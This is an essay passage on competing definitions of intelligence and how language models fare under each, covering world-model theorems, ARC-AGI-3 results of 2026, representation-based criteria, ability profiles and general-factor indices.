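We can therefore reasonably predict that if a language model reliably reaches goals that take many steps in some environment, we should be able to recover the relevant parts of that environment from its choices. If we can't, either its success doesn't extend to enough different goals or the environment doesn't meet one of the premises. A system could succeed at a few fixed tasks by memorising the moves, without modelling the environment.

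The theorem doesn't apply to a storm, since nobody can give a storm a goal and watch it choose differently. It doesn't apply to an ant colony as a whole either. A colony looks for food and nests, but we can't ask it to find food on at most six of its next ten trips. The ants' trails carry information about which path is shorter, but we know that from how the trails work, not from this proof. The theorem would apply to a robot or an animal that could pursue enough different goals, whatever it was made of.

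### Do different systems become alike?

Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as neural networks improve, their internal representations become more similar, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They compared networks by checking which items each one places close together. If an image network places a photograph of a cat near photographs of lions, a language network should place the corresponding captions near one another too. Similarity was higher for more capable language models but reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

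The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that if two agents meet its premises in the same environment, the models we recover from them can't differ by more than the sum of their maximum errors. At depth 101, the models recovered from two agents in the better column of the table could differ by at most 0.15 in the probability they give to an event that happens half the time. The agents could still store this information in completely different ways. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some convergence among capable systems, but not the kind that Huh and colleagues measured. Neither result is a reason to expect a storm to resemble a language model.

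### Two proofs

In late 2026, AI systems settled two famous mathematical problems, and any useful account of intelligence has to distinguish systems that can do this from those that can't. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated by adding up products of entries in a square table of numbers. The determinant uses the same products with some signs reversed, and a computer can find it quickly. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent is not bounded by any fixed power of the table's size.

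On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that the paper constructs an operator on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no smaller closed subspace into itself, except the one containing only zero. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

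Membership in a broad class doesn't reflect this achievement, since older language models belong to the same classes. The measures that come with the definitions vary in how well they reflect it. In Legg and Hutter's sum, mathematical research is a small part of an infinite collection of environments, as chess is for Deep Blue. The size of a goal in space and time doesn't distinguish a successful proof from a failed one. Pezzulo and Levin say that the cognitive light cone has further dimensions, including the complexity of goals and the variety of means, and that a system can be strong in one and weak in another. A proof would presumably count under complexity, but they give no unit for it. The achievement also barely affects bits per character, since five pages are a tiny part of any large collection of text.

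World models don't explain the achievement. In a proof checker, the result of each step is certain, so P is always 0 or 1 and the maximum error in the theorem is zero. A student who has learned the rules can predict each step's result just as well. The hard part is finding the right series of steps among a vast number of wrong ones. Achille and Soatto propose measuring how much faster a system finds a checkable solution than brute force would. That measure fits this case best, although nobody can calculate the brute-force time exactly.

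### Do the extra premises do all the work?

A critic can object that the word "intelligence" adds nothing here, because we could delete it from the compression studies and the theorem without changing any result. The studies use test scores, and the theorem uses success rates, depths and probabilities.

Defenders can reply that a concept needn't yield predictions by itself. To predict that whales must come to the surface to breathe, we need to know that they live in the sea as well as that they are mammals. Defenders can add that the broad concept suggested where to look, since a researcher who thinks that intelligence requires neurons has little reason to seek a theorem that covers language models, robots and animals.

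The reply is weak for the compression studies. The idea that intelligence is prediction may have suggested them, but it doesn't explain their results, which would hold even if the idea were wrong. Nobody has shown that the results extend beyond language models.

It is stronger for the theorem. One of the theorem's premises is that the system, whatever it is made of, succeeds at many different goals. This is close to what Legg and Hutter meant by intelligence, and the proof fails without it. The match isn't exact, because Legg and Hutter consider many environments, while the theorem considers many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge, including which of two linked variables causes the other.

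The critic is right that we can't infer that a system has a world model just because it is intelligent in the broad sense, since systems that only respond to the present moment are also intelligent in that sense. We also need to know that the system is competent at enough goals that take enough steps. But such competence is a higher degree of the property that the broad definition describes, not a separate fact about language or neural networks.

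## Narrower definitions and what each says about language models

Critics who find the broad definitions uninformative can propose a stricter condition. One is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, another on whether it has representations that can be mistaken, and a third on whether it can do a lot with a few ideas. All three exclude storms, so the objection about weather doesn't apply to them. But they have different implications for language models, and each gives up something that the broad definitions kept.

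### Learning new skills from little experience

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

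efficiency = G / (P + E)

The "solution" is the shortest program that reaches a chosen standard at the task, and P, E and G are each a share of it. P is prior knowledge, the share that the system contained at the start. E is experience, the share that it received during training. G is the difficulty of generalising, the share that the shortest program for the training examples does not provide. The full formula averages over tasks and courses of training, and gives more weight to tasks that matter more.

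Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game for which G is 0.4, and each gets 0.3 of the solution from practice. If the first began with half the solution, because its developer had built in the rules of similar games, its efficiency is 0.4/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. If the second began with only a tenth, its efficiency is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. They play equally well, but the second counts as twice as intelligent at this task. The formula adjusts for prior knowledge, which search efficiency does not, but it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system.

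An ant colony would do badly by Chollet's definition. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) gives the reason without the formula. We wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over 100 kilometres, or a person intelligent for learning to walk, because evolution gives such abilities to nearly every member of the species. The paper says much the same about the nests that ants and bees build. Chollet's definition treats these abilities as prior knowledge, so a colony would get credit only for learning to do something that evolution had not already prepared it for. A storm would get no credit because it acquires no skills.

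### The games of 2026

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to control for prior knowledge and experience instead of calculating them. They rely only on "core knowledge" that people acquire early in childhood, such as the concept of an object and counting. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

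ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than people who are new to the game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the human figures come from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who finished. This standard is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

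The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

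Each score measures a model together with its harness, the program that connects it to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives each model's best score. The figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Only its notes carry over | Its reasoning carries over too |
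|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game where no leading model had passed the first with the standard harness.

The score therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary. People who play these games remember why they made their last move, so the right-hand column is arguably the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone, but even under that condition Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%. The choice of boundary changes how efficient the models look, but the best of them learn unfamiliar games either way.

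Prior knowledge is harder to account for. Counting actions measures a player's experience within a game but not what the player knew beforehand, and a language model has read a great deal about video games. Developers can also give a model extra practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest, which scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, made heavy use of synthetic data. Practice on invented puzzles raises P in Chollet's formula and so lowers efficiency, but on the test it only raises the score.

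*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open language model, that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with no internet access and no weights trained on the test games. The system tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It must have learned those games during the test, but we still don't know how much of its general method came from earlier training. People also bring prior knowledge, from evolution and from years of play, and nobody has measured their prior knowledge and the system's on the same scale.

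By this criterion, the leading models of late 2026 are highly intelligent, at least at short games with fixed rules. ARC Prize points out that its games have predictable mechanics and definite goals, and doesn't claim that a perfect score amounts to AGI. No matter how it is tested, the criterion also gives no credit for skills that a system already has. A doctor who knew all of medicine but could learn nothing more would score zero from then on, even though she would still be useful to most patients.

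### Representations that can be wrong

The philosopher Fred Adams objects to broad definitions for a different reason. In *Cognition wars* (2018), he argues that biologists who write about choice and learning in plants and bacteria have changed the subject. He accuses them of equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within an argument. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, report his view that a plant doesn't "choose" in the same sense that a person named Anna chooses water instead of beer. If he is right, we can't infer anything about the plant from what we know about Anna's mind.

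Adams grants that plants use information, but says a garage door does too if it stops closing when its sensor detects an object. He compares the door with plants whose leaves fold when the temperature drops. He thinks cognition requires representations, which differ from a sensor's signals in at least two ways. They can be false even when everything is working, as when somebody believes a shop is open after it has closed. They also present things under an aspect, meaning in one way rather than another. Anna can want water without wanting H₂O if she has never heard of hydrogen, but a root that grows towards water also grows towards H₂O.

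Segundo-Ortin and Calvo agree that hard-wired reactions aren't cognitive, but deny that plants are limited to them. They cite an experiment in which researchers divided a pea plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and the other with a variable one. The plant grew more roots in the constant pot when the supply there met its needs, but more in the variable pot when the constant supply was too small for it to survive and the variable one offered some chance of doing better. They also cite *Lavatera cretica*, a plant in the mallow family, whose leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise and keep doing so for several days without tracking the sun.

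Adams accepts that anticipation sounds like a cognitive ability, but says it is one only if its mechanism involves representations of the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that he confuses the question of whether plants anticipate events with the question of what explains it when they do. They argue that requiring representations from the start begs the question against theories of cognition that do without them.

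One way to apply Adams's condition to the leaves is to imagine turning the pot around at dusk. The leaves would presumably face the wrong way the next morning. That looks like a mistake, and a simple light sensor couldn't make it, because there is no sunlight to sense at night. But an alarm clock set for the wrong hour makes the same kind of mistake, so making such mistakes can't be enough for cognition. The turning leaves also don't show that the plant represents the sunrise under any particular aspect. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo themselves warn that some plant behaviour may follow simple rules, such as "salt overrides gravity", and that more research is needed to tell these cases apart.

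Lyon, Keijzer, Arendt and Levin give a more pragmatic reply in *Reframing cognition* (2021). They leave it to personal choice whether to call bacteria cognitive, and think it matters more whether treating bacteria as cognitive leads to productive research.

Such research could be worthwhile even if plants and bacteria aren't cognitive. We can treat a broad concept of cognition as a hypothesis about which things belong together. Researchers test it by looking for further similarities, beyond those the concept already includes, that help to explain or control the things it covers. They have reason to keep the concept if they find some, and they learn something about where cognition stops if they don't. This applies Carnap's test of fruitfulness before anyone knows whether the concept will pass. It answers only part of Adams's charge, because although biologists may give "choose" a new sense,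 they still can't borrow conclusions that depend on the old one.

*Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes comparing explanations to decide when such borrowing is legitimate. Suppose the best explanation of an ability in people or other clear cases relies on a certain structure, and the best explanation of a plant's behaviour relies on a similar structure that has the same function. Then we have some reason to draw similar conclusions about the plant. This support covers only that ability, and we should withdraw it if a simpler explanation does equally well. For the peas, this would support saying that they are sensitive to risk, but not that plants are cognitive in general.

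The rule also applies to other systems. Psychologists often explain a person's quick decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. The explanation of how ants choose a nest, with scouts gathering until there is a quorum, has much the same structure, so we have some reason to say that a colony makes decisions. Adams would probably still not call what the colony does "cognition". The trail on the long branch misled the ants in one sense, but it accurately recorded where ants had walked and did not represent that path as the shorter one.

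### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can look directly for representations in a language model and change them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network of the same general kind to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in that position. Its predictions followed the board it represented even though that board didn't match the moves it had received, which is much closer to a false belief than anything in a garage door. Arghal and colleagues' maze results support the same conclusion, since many of the model's wrong moves were right on the map they reconstructed from its activity. We explain a walker's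 wrong turn by a mistaken map in the same way, so the rule of comparing explanations favours the model here.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) also provides some evidence about aspects. It found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A fact available to GPT-4 under one description was often unavailable under the other. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because any system that works with text is sensitive to wording, including a search engine that only matches words.

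There is therefore a stronger case that language models meet Adams's conditions as stated than that plants or ant colonies do. Adams might still deny that the models are cognitive, because in earlier work with Kenneth Aizawa he held that truly cognitive states can't get their meaning from other people's conventions, as the words on a page do. One could argue that a model's states get all their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, although nobody assigned meanings to the Othello network's internal states.

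The drawback of this criterion is that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is intelligent. We need to examine its mechanism and have a theory of what makes an internal state a representation. Philosophers disagree about that at least as much as they do about intelligence.

### More with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish intelligence from capability in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. A pocket calculator is capable because it contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't draw an analogy between two of them or modify one for a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic yet explain more and more with a modest set of ideas, which Krakauer and colleagues call doing "more with less".

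This definition requires a system to use coarse-grainings internally to solve a broad range of problems. A coarse-graining is a description that leaves out most of the detail and still predicts what will happen, as when engineers describe water by its pressure and total mass instead of tracking every molecule. The best ones also carry over to new subjects. Physicists have used the inverse square law, which says that an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, for gravity, electricity and sound.

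Forecasters use coarse-grained quantities to predict a storm, but the storm doesn't use them, so it fails the condition. An ant colony comes closer to meeting it. Krakauer and colleagues include trail-laying among their examples of emergence, and ants respond to the strength of a trail, which sums up the movements of many other ants. But a colony uses trails for a narrow set of problems and doesn't adapt its solution to one problem to solve another, so it seems capable but not intelligent in this sense.

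In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues reached a similar verdict on language models. They saw emergent capability at best, and little reason to expect more from training aimed at benchmarks. They also cited Anthropic's finding that describing the mechanism behind even a simple response seems to require an overwhelmingly large causal diagram. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a diagram of every neuron behind a person's answer would be overwhelming too. By their own account of emergence, what matters is whether a smaller description also works. For the Othello network it does, since the position of the discs predicts its moves and the network uses that position internally.

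The games of 2026 provide a more direct test. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra condensed unfamiliar games into its own compact notation for objects, controls and ordered plans. When it could also write and run code, it built tools. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Krakauer and colleagues say calculators lack this kind of modification. They could reply that Astra made a new set of tools for each game, which seems closer to doing more with more. To settle this, we would need to know how much the tools for different games had in common.

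Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check it. The main ideas of the proof were already known, so formalising it is mostly evidence of capability. Solving the open problems is better evidence of intelligence, because they had no known solutions.

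VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) appeared in late November, after AI systems had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. It maintains that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. But less than a week later, Anthropic posted a five-page argument about invariant subspaces that a model had found. The argument proves a lot with little material, however much computing it took to find.

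The results of 2026 count strongly against the view that language models are just collections of calculators. They don't yet show whether the models produce ideas that meet Krakauer and colleagues' highest standard, which is to go on to explain things in several fields, as the inverse square law did. Nobody can tell within weeks whether a new argument will do that. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is designing its next test, ARC-AGI-4, around tasks that require new ideas.

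The criterion is weak because "less" could refer to several things. Astra used fewer actions than people, but a run through the whole set of games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as increasingly cheap and fast problem-solving, so the money and energy should count. But they would need to say how many extra dollars would offset saving one action, or replacing ten ideas with one.

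### Did anyone pick these criteria to keep machines out?

A narrow criterion is less likely to be an excuse to exclude machines or keep people at the top if its author stated it in advance and a machine could then meet it. Chollet's definition does well on both counts. He published it in 2019, and when a machine beat the human baseline in 2026, ARC Prize announced the result and admitted that it had expected otherwise.

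The successive versions of the test deserve more suspicion than the definition. ARC Prize designs them to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, so each new version contains tasks that people can do and current AI systems can't. We learn something when scores on one version rise from below 1% to 100% within a year, but we learn little from low scores on a new version, because the designers chose its tasks partly because current systems fail them.

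The tests also favour people because ARC Prize calibrates the difficulty on human participants and people can solve every game, so a system gains nothing from abilities that no human has. This fits Wolfram's guess that workable definitions end up depending on human details. But testing systems against people doesn't guarantee that people will do better, since Watt measured engines against horses and engines soon outperformed them.

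Critics may apply a criterion more strictly to machines than to people. By Krakauer and colleagues' criterion, a student who passes an examination by memorising a separate method for every type of question is capable but not intelligent, and many teachers would agree. Adams's criterion is easier to apply unevenly, because we normally accept that people have representations on the basis of what they say and do, without examining their brains. If we required the same internal evidence for everyone, the case for the Othello network's representation of the board would be stronger than the case for most particular human beliefs.

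Pothos and Widdows chose their criteria by starting from human achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories, which they conclude depend on language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. This starting point clearly favours people, but the conclusion does so less, because they find everything on the list except complex language in many other animals. They think chatbots lack only embodiment and, apparently, awareness. Embodiment is the most questionable requirement, because it excludes a chatbot whatever it can do.

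### A survey of researchers

Do other researchers share these criteria? Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked researchers in machine learning, language processing, neuroscience and other fields which of ten criteria mattered to their use of the word "intelligence". They also asked which ones current systems based on language models lacked, and received 303 complete responses. These are some of the results:

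| Criterion | Important | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. Embodiment was the one criterion that more respondents called lacking than important, so a definition that excludes language models for having no body relies on a criterion most of these researchers didn't use. Generalization and adaptability, which respondents often chose together, are close to what Chollet tries to measure. Reaching goals, which is central to several of the broad definitions, was much less popular. However, Legg and Hutter's requirement of many different environments captures some of what respondents meant by adaptability.

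At the time of the survey, more than half the respondents thought that existing systems lacked adaptability, which Højer and colleagues defined as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. Anyone who applied that definition consistently would have to reconsider after ARC-AGI-3, but the survey doesn't show how many have.

The sample has limits too. Respondents volunteered, and 240 of them worked or studied in academia. The 16% who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to call existing systems intelligent. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Many of them left just after the questions about their background, perhaps because they found it hard to say what intelligence is.

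Those who did finish relied on an average of between six and seven of the ten criteria, based on the sum of the percentages. Any definition that keeps only one therefore leaves out most of what these researchers meant by the word.

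## Replacing the single word with a profile of abilities

If researchers judge intelligence by several criteria, a language model may meet some and fail others. One response is to list what a system can do instead of asking whether it is intelligent. Whether such a list loses anything depends on whether "intelligence" names one capacity or many.

### One capacity or many

Oldenburg and colleagues use the name "realists" for people who believe that a single process underlies intelligence in every system, that scientists can discover this process, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Legg and Hutter's measure is a clear example of this approach. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each bound up with a particular body, setting and evolutionary history, so we can't rank a migrating bird against a slime mould because no standard applies to both. Many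 researchers fall in between. For example, someone might think that a universal process exists but still test one skill at a time because nobody has a practical universal test.

Pluralists and realists disagree about what desert ants' navigation shows. An ant looking for food tracks how far and in which directions it has walked, and uses this to return in a straight line. If it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, its nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away. The method suits featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where there are obstacles and landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists reply that animals in both habitats face the same problem, how to plan a path under uncertainty, and merely solve it in different ways. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the observer's description.

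The pluralist answer is unconvincing for this ant. Sailors without landmarks or satellites also work out their position by adding up distances and directions, so they share the ant's method as well as its problem. The octopus is a better example for pluralists, because it does much of its neural processing in its arms. Before ranking an octopus, we would have to decide whether to rank the animal or the arm. Realists can say that they rank the process, wherever it runs, but they still have to say where one process ends and another begins.

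### If every survivor is intelligent

A version of the objection about ants and weather also applies to pluralism. If a cognitive strategy counts as intelligent when it lets its owner adapt successfully to its surroundings, then every living species is intelligent, because all of them have adapted. Pluralists also reject any common standard, so they can't say that some species are more intelligent than others. "Intelligent" then means little more than "has a way of coping that works". Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that a concept that applies to everything has no explanatory value.

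The argument applies only to definitions that cover a wide range of systems and don't allow for degrees of intelligence. It therefore doesn't affect Legg and Hutter's measure, which ranks the systems it covers, or support objections to that measure based on ants and storms.

It is an exaggeration to say that even pluralism counts everything as intelligent. The definition excludes storms, which have no cognitive strategies, and it allows comparisons within a species. A pluralist can say that a desert ant that loses count of its distance is worse than its nestmates at getting home. But the argument is a good one against calling language models intelligent in this sense. Developers keep the models that people find useful, so we learn almost nothing from hearing that a popular model has a strategy suited to its setting.

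Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that a pluralist would find other properties more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is given its surroundings and its own features, and how innovative it is compared with other agents. These properties are relational, so a cat can be dangerous to mice but not to elephants.

Realists can reply that they have always used "intelligence" to mean efficiency under given constraints. Pluralists respond that this works only if we can compare one system's constraints with another's. The constraints on an ant's brain are hard to compare with those on a model in a data centre, but those on two language models running on the same chips are much easier to compare. The dispute therefore matters less when we compare language models with each other than when we compare them with ants.

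### Eighteen scales

A profile is worth having only if it predicts something. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one could predict which questions a language model will get right.

They began with the questions and wrote 18 scales for rating what each one requires. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with examples for every level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves the marble while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

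OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher. A model that fails a science question of this kind is more likely to lack the science than, say, the arithmetic. They then fit a curve of roughly this form:

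P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level the question demands, and k sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. The model's ability, a, is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would correctly answer about 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% of those at level 5.

Unlike an ordinary test score, an ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of these science questions right. If the examiners repeated every level 5 question 500 times, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Calculating an ability also doesn't require other models' results.

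A profile can also explain a failure. If a task requires level 4 of some ability and the model has only level 2, we can expect the model to fail and say which ability it lacked. To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of 15 models, using only a question's 18 ratings and how hard its answer is to guess. They measured how often the forest gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The forests averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and did much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

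The scales are fruitful in Carnap's sense because they help predict results on tasks that weren't used to train the predictor. They also help with an old argument about whether AI can reason. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the *Nature* study, gives the answer as yes, up to a point. Earlier studies seemed to contradict each other because their tests demanded different levels of the same abilities.

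The strongest model in the experiment was OpenAI's o1. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions got worse mainly for models that reason at length before answering, and Zhou and colleagues think this was partly because they had too few questions hard enough for such models. Current models are much better than o1, so profiling one would need harder questions. The first version of the scales also covers only text.

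### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a profile of abilities to set a single threshold. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores are correlated in people. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score.

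| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These were still the newest official scores in August 2026, when the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no model later than GPT-5, which came out a year earlier. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028.

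The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, a category that includes tasks such as summarising the ending of a draft novel the user shared the day before. The zero depends on what counts as part of the system, since a model with a file of notes could look up the ending.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one area hide the complete absence of another. An alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, but then a single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie, although GPT-5 is plainly more capable. Whoever chooses a formula for the total has to decide how much ability in mathematics makes up for a lack of memory, and the list of abilities doesn't determine that.

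The definition has some protection against bias. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychological theory fixed the ten areas before anyone scored an AI system, so a developer can't pass by picking the areas where its model excels. The equal weights and adapted tests were chosen more recently, with AI in mind.

### One factor behind many tests

If the abilities in a profile tend to rise and fall together, one number may describe them nearly as well as ten or eighteen. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor, g, was responsible. Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, and 0.68 when the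 two benchmarks came from different categories.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. A model scores high if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere score poorly on it. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Less than a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

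The index ranks models, but the gaps between their scores are less meaningful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The index rose by about 12 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5 and by about 12 more between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, but we can't conclude that the two improvements were equal.

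The correlations may also exaggerate how closely abilities go together. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two old models and two new ones take tests in mathematics and coding:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10% | 20% |
| Old B | 20% | 10% |
| New A | 80% | 90% |
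| New B | 90% | 80% |

Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. But across all four models, the rank correlation between the two abilities is 0.6, because the new models beat the old ones at both. That correlation doesn't help someone choose between the two new models.

Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one dominant dimension and a smaller second one, named after Anthropic's Claude models. The ADeLe Team, which created the 18 scales, notes that other studies found one factor or three, and attributes the disagreement to the narrow range of benchmarks and the changing set of models. Factor analysis, the usual method, finds patterns in how the members of a group differ, so it can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks.

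For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so comparing them would not reveal that this ability exists, even though most people have it. Hendrycks and colleagues could find the gap only because they based their list on human abilities.

A profile still adds information when benchmarks share a common factor. A correlation of 0.73 means that one benchmark's ranking accounts for only about half the variation in another's (0.73² ≈ 0.53). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark but 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results look very uneven, but the percentages alone are poor evidence because one test may be harder. Zhou and colleagues' scales could show how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

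Realists and pluralists can accept all these figures and still disagree about what they mean. A realist sees the rise from 150 to 174 as progress along a single dimension of intelligence, while a pluralist may say that developers have become good at building models that do well on the tests we choose. Oldenburg and colleagues quote the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. The comparison is weaker now that AI systems have settled famous open problems, but this doesn't show that they did so through a single capacity.

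### Why the factor doesn't extend to ants and storms

Even a perfect common factor among language models wouldn't put an ant colony or a storm on the same scale. Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and shoe size are correlated because they all increase with age, so we could combine them into an index that ranks the children quite well. But the index wouldn't apply to a tree, which has a height but no vocabulary.

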